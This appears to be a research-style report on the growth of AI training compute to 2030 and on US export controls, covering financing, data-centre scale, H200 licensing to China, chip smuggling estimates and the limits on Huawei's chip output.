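Developers had enough hardware to train a model with the forecast 2e27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, reached about 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. At 40% utilisation and with 8-bit arithmetic, a site of that size could perform 2e27 FLOP in about six weeks. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimated that OpenAI's Abilene site could train a model with 4e27 FLOP in 2026, twice the forecast. If no one has trained a model that large, developers more likely preferred to use their chips for something else than lacked the chips to do it.

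### Can the trend last until 2030?

*AI in 2030* argues that supply can grow fast enough. Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing 4x to 5x a year, which would give the largest models of 2030 about 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025. Installed capacity needed to grow only 2.3x a year, because training runs started out using only a small share of it. Companies had already planned their spending through 2028, and AI revenue was growing fast enough to justify more. Epoch AI considered investment the largest uncertainty.

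Epoch AI projected that revenue would grow about 3x a year, but Anthropic's annualised revenue has since risen about fivefold, from roughly $9 billion in December 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026.

Epoch AI has also published an argument that lead times will slow growth in compute. A developer can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a leading-edge fab takes four to five years. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. If investors want to see returns from one round before they fund the next, growth must slow as projects get bigger. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Training runs could still grow 5x a year for another year or two if developers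 used a larger share of their chips for each run.

Investors have not waited in this way so far. The lead-time argument started from 2.2x annual growth in OpenAI's compute spending, but the company planned to triple it in 2026, to about $50 billion. The physical delays are harder to avoid, as with TSMC's new N3 fabs.

*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar conclusion based on cost. It estimates that the price of a leading training system rises 2.35x a year, from about $25 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. It argues that nobody will pay $770 billion unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop rising, training compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4x a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050.

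The 2030 price depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. *AI in 2030* found that the hardware cost of large clusters had risen 1.9x a year. At that rate, $25 billion would grow to about $330 billion by 2030, less than half of $770 billion.

One reader of the essay replied that growth after the boom would be closer to 1.56x a year, with chip production rising 1.3x and chips improving 1.2x. The reader also expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink as demand weakened, making systems cheaper. The author answered that removing those margins would save less than three of the 22 years. Both expect growth to fall by more than half once spending levels off, so the main question for 2030 is when spending will level off.

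### Inference and the size of data centres

Inference could take chips from training before total supply runs short. *AI in 2030* argues that this is unlikely, because developers can substitute training compute for inference compute. With about ten times more training compute, they can get the same quality of output from ten times less inference. A developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could switch to 10 of each and cut its total from 101 to 20. This gives developers a strong reason to keep the two roughly balanced, but they may not do so when paying customers are waiting. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If research and training fell from half of a developer's compute to a fifth, its largest feasible run would shrink 2.5-fold.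 That would remove about two years of the margin if the largest run's share grows 1.6x a year.

Newer chips reduce this pressure because they run models more efficiently per unit of compute. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6x, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much agent work. If demand for agents grows less than 4.6x a year, developers can serve it with a smaller share of their compute and leave more for training.

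The size of individual sites is a separate limit. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year, which is slower than the growth in training compute. Its power capacity has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, another SpaceXAI site, would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and that no site would reach 2 million until October 2027. The largest site in its projections for January 2028 has 3.7 million, but a training run in 2030 would need about 20 million if training compute stays on trend. Developers will have to train across several sites at once, as Google did with Gemini Ultra.

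### Will investors keep paying?

The International AI Safety Report made its conclusion conditional on continued investment, which is now harder to sustain. The capital spending of five of the largest cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building at the same pace.

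Lenders have so far been willing to fund AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres and chips, for a programme the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, and Broadcom guaranteed part of the repayment on $30 billion of it. Most of the debt Broadcom backed pays 5.75% interest, while the debt it didn't back pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are repaid last. Google gave similar support to five data-centre projects. Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

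This is good evidence for 2026 and 2027, but weaker for 2030. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. At about $35 billion a gigawatt, the chips alone would cost around $700 billion. The companies guaranteeing this financing also earn money from AI spending, so a fall in that spending would weaken them just as borrowers needed their help.

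AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026 because investors feared that AI companies would cut back on spending. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares and could make lenders more cautious, but they don't cancel existing orders. Nvidia increased its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October, and raised its growth forecast in November, during the sell-off. Those commitments will support chip production for a while, even if AI companies start to cut back.

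## How do export controls change who gets the chips?

Export controls on finished AI chips mainly move a limited supply between countries. If the US government stops Nvidia from selling a chip in China, Nvidia sells it elsewhere, and the world's total barely changes. Controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also limit how many chips China can make for itself.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report doesn't discuss export controls in its paragraph on chip production. This omission makes little difference to its forecast for the largest training run, since a US company will probably do that run and the controls leave US companies slightly more chips. But the controls strongly affect whether a Chinese developer can train on the same scale.

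### From the first controls to the H200

The US first applied export controls to chipmaking equipment and specific companies, then extended them to advanced AI chips in general in October 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The US has revised the controls repeatedly since.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | Controls on chipmaking equipment and on sales to specific companies, such as Huawei |
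| October 2022 | Broad controls on advanced AI chips |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which also cover the slower chips Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China |
| Later in 2025 | Partial loosening, including H20 licences |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies |

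As of December 2026, the US still refuses by default to license sales of Nvidia's Blackwell or Rubin chips to China, but it decides case by case on the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X. The Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) introduced the case-by-case review and limits it to chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000. This score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The H200, which is an H100 with more memory, scores about 16,000 (2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second × 8).

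The rule covers only chips exported from the United States, where an independent laboratory must test samples from every shipment. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, so those bound for China pass through the US first, where the government charges a 25% import tariff.

### How many chips have reached China?

Far fewer chips have reached China than US officials have approved. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to data released by a House committee and reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). About 31% of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military.

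Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. That would be about 70,000 chips at $34,000 each, the H100's launch price. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia's interim chief executive gave no reason.

China's import restrictions have limited H200 deliveries more than US export controls have. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because China hadn't approved large imports, according to two anonymous Reuters sources cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials reportedly planned to allow fewer than 200,000 in total, for training, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for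 inference. When the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since 600,000 H200s would be worth about $20 billion. Either Nvidia hasn't booked most of them as sales or the anonymous estimate is too high. In either case, the number of H200s that have legally entered mainland China is probably in the tens of thousands.

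Chinese companies clearly want more chips. By the end of October, sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export legally. The combined list price of those cards is over $35 billion.

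### Do H200 exports take capacity from US customers?

To prevent this, the January rule requires an exporter to certify that filling Chinese orders won't delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. The exporter must also certify that the exports won't divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make chips on a "similar node or more advanced" for US users.

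The H200 competes with Blackwell chips for 5-nanometre-class wafers, but it doesn't use the scarce N3 process. Making 879,000 H200s takes only about 33,000 wafers, or roughly 1% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025.

Memory is a bigger problem. An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM, about half as much as a B300. If all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, their HBM could instead supply about 430,000 B300s, which have the combined computing power of about a million H100s. So when HBM is the limiting input, other customers can lose slightly more computing power than China gains. H200s also need advanced packaging, though not always from TSMC.

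The foundry clause doesn't mention HBM or packaging, so an exporter could satisfy it while using memory that would have gone into Blackwell chips. The clause on delayed orders would cover a delay from any cause, but it is hard to enforce in a shortage because lead times get longer for everyone and the exporter supplies the evidence. The bureau can check that evidence, but its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

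For each product, the rule also caps the computing power shipped to China at 50% of what the exporter has shipped to US customers. This gives US customers little protection, because the cap counts all US sales since the product's launch. Nvidia could use its past US sales to qualify a large new batch of H200s for export while US customers wait for Blackwell chips. The condition works best for chips that Nvidia had already made, since their memory and packaging can no longer be used for other chips.

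### Where the chips have gone

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* based on customs records and domestic production data. Export controls can't explain the whole gap, because the largest cloud companies are American and China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Those six would probably have bought fewer chips than their American competitors even without the controls.

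Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median of 660,000 is about a third of China's total, which implies that China has about 2 million. The bottom of the range is well supported, because indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. Everything above that is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

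Trade statistics offer a partial check on the median estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $34,000 a chip, the difference would buy fewer than 100,000 chips, so most of the chips in that estimate must have come by other routes or under other labels. An earlier study from the think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000.

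Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without importing them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute at 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including access to Western cloud services. A second estimate, inferred from what Chinese companies do with AI, came to 2.8 million, but its author says it involved a good deal of guesswork.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this rented access. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That is only about 750 H100s. Data centres already over the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Malaysia,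 Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on, but it exempts US-owned customers. How much access Chinese companies lose will depend on how many licences the bureau grants.

### What limits Huawei's output?

Huawei's Ascend chips, China's leading AI chips, made up roughly 6% of the AI chips sold worldwide in 2025. But most are weaker than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

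Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has reached its projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has just under 80,000. At 40% utilisation and with 8-bit arithmetic, Horinger could match Grok 4's training compute in about three months. A run of 2e27 FLOP, the International AI Safety Report's forecast for the end of 2026, would take it about a year.

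Huawei gets most of its logic dies from SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it makes 7-nanometre-class chips by exposing some layers several times with older equipment. Each extra step takes time and can introduce defects, so SMIC gets fewer working dies from a wafer. Kessler told Congress that China could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. That is hard to reconcile with a 6% share, because 200,000 is 6% of only 3.3 million chips, and the world bought many more. Part of the difference may come from dies that TSMC made and middlemen diverted to Huawei. TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more over them, according to Reuters reporting cited by the data company WireScreen.

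Memory may now be the tighter limit. Chinese companies stocked up on HBM in 2024, before the controls arrived. WireScreen, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that middlemen also got around the controls by attaching Samsung's HBM to a cheap logic die with weak solder, so that buyers in China could remove the memory and reuse it. Huawei reportedly stockpiled millions of stacks. Once those run out, it will depend on Chinese memory makers, which have little experience producing HBM.

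Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. If Nvidia's output grows 2.5x a year, Huawei could fall from 4% of Nvidia's output to 1% in two years even though its own output grew by about half.

Huawei's newer chips address some of these weaknesses. In September 2025, Huawei announced that the Ascend 950 would use Huawei-designed HBM and support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, at about half the speed of an H100. Huawei would then no longer need foreign HBM suppliers, if Chinese factories can make enough of its design.

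Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips, and SemiAnalysis considers it a generation ahead of its rivals in this respect. But reaching a given computing power this way takes more dies and more HBM, and Huawei is short of both.

### Do the controls protect US supply or speed up China's?

The controls keep scarce chips available to US companies, but only a small number. If new capacity grows 2.5x again in 2026, chipmakers will sell about 33 million H100-equivalents. The 879,000 chips that the US approved for China are less than 3% of that total, and the 3.4 million that companies asked to ship are about 10%. At that growth rate, losing 3% would set other buyers back by less than two weeks, and losing 10% by about six weeks.

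The same chips would matter much more to China, since 879,000 H200s would add over 40% to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025. The better argument for controls is therefore that they keep China behind. The think tank IFP argues that chip restrictions are the best way to maximise the US lead in computing power in the short term.

Critics reply that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market and pushes China to build a supply chain beyond US control. When the US began licensing the H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security quoted Kessler making a related argument, that sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Some evidence supports this view. James reported that Chinese chips had already taken over much of the market by the time the first H200s arrived, and tripled prices for Nvidia servers make any domestic alternative more attractive.

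But Huawei was expanding even when Nvidia could freely sell China chips below the export limits. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 Ascends, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. IFP argues that Beijing would favour Chinese chips whatever the US did, and that the equipment controls stop Huawei from making enough of them. In 2026, Beijing kept most H200s out after the US had agreed to sell them, which fits IFP's first claim. It also fits the critics' account, because a government that has lost access to US chips several times has good reason not to depend on them again.

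Banning exports of finished chips raises demand for Huawei's Ascends, while restricting equipment and HBM stops Huawei from meeting that demand. For now, the supply of dies and memory limits Huawei's output more than demand does, so the number of H200s allowed into China probably has little effect on how many Ascends Huawei makes. That could change as new Chinese plants open. Fabs take three to five years to build, so projects that China started in response to the October 2022 rules should reach production between late 2025 and late 2027.
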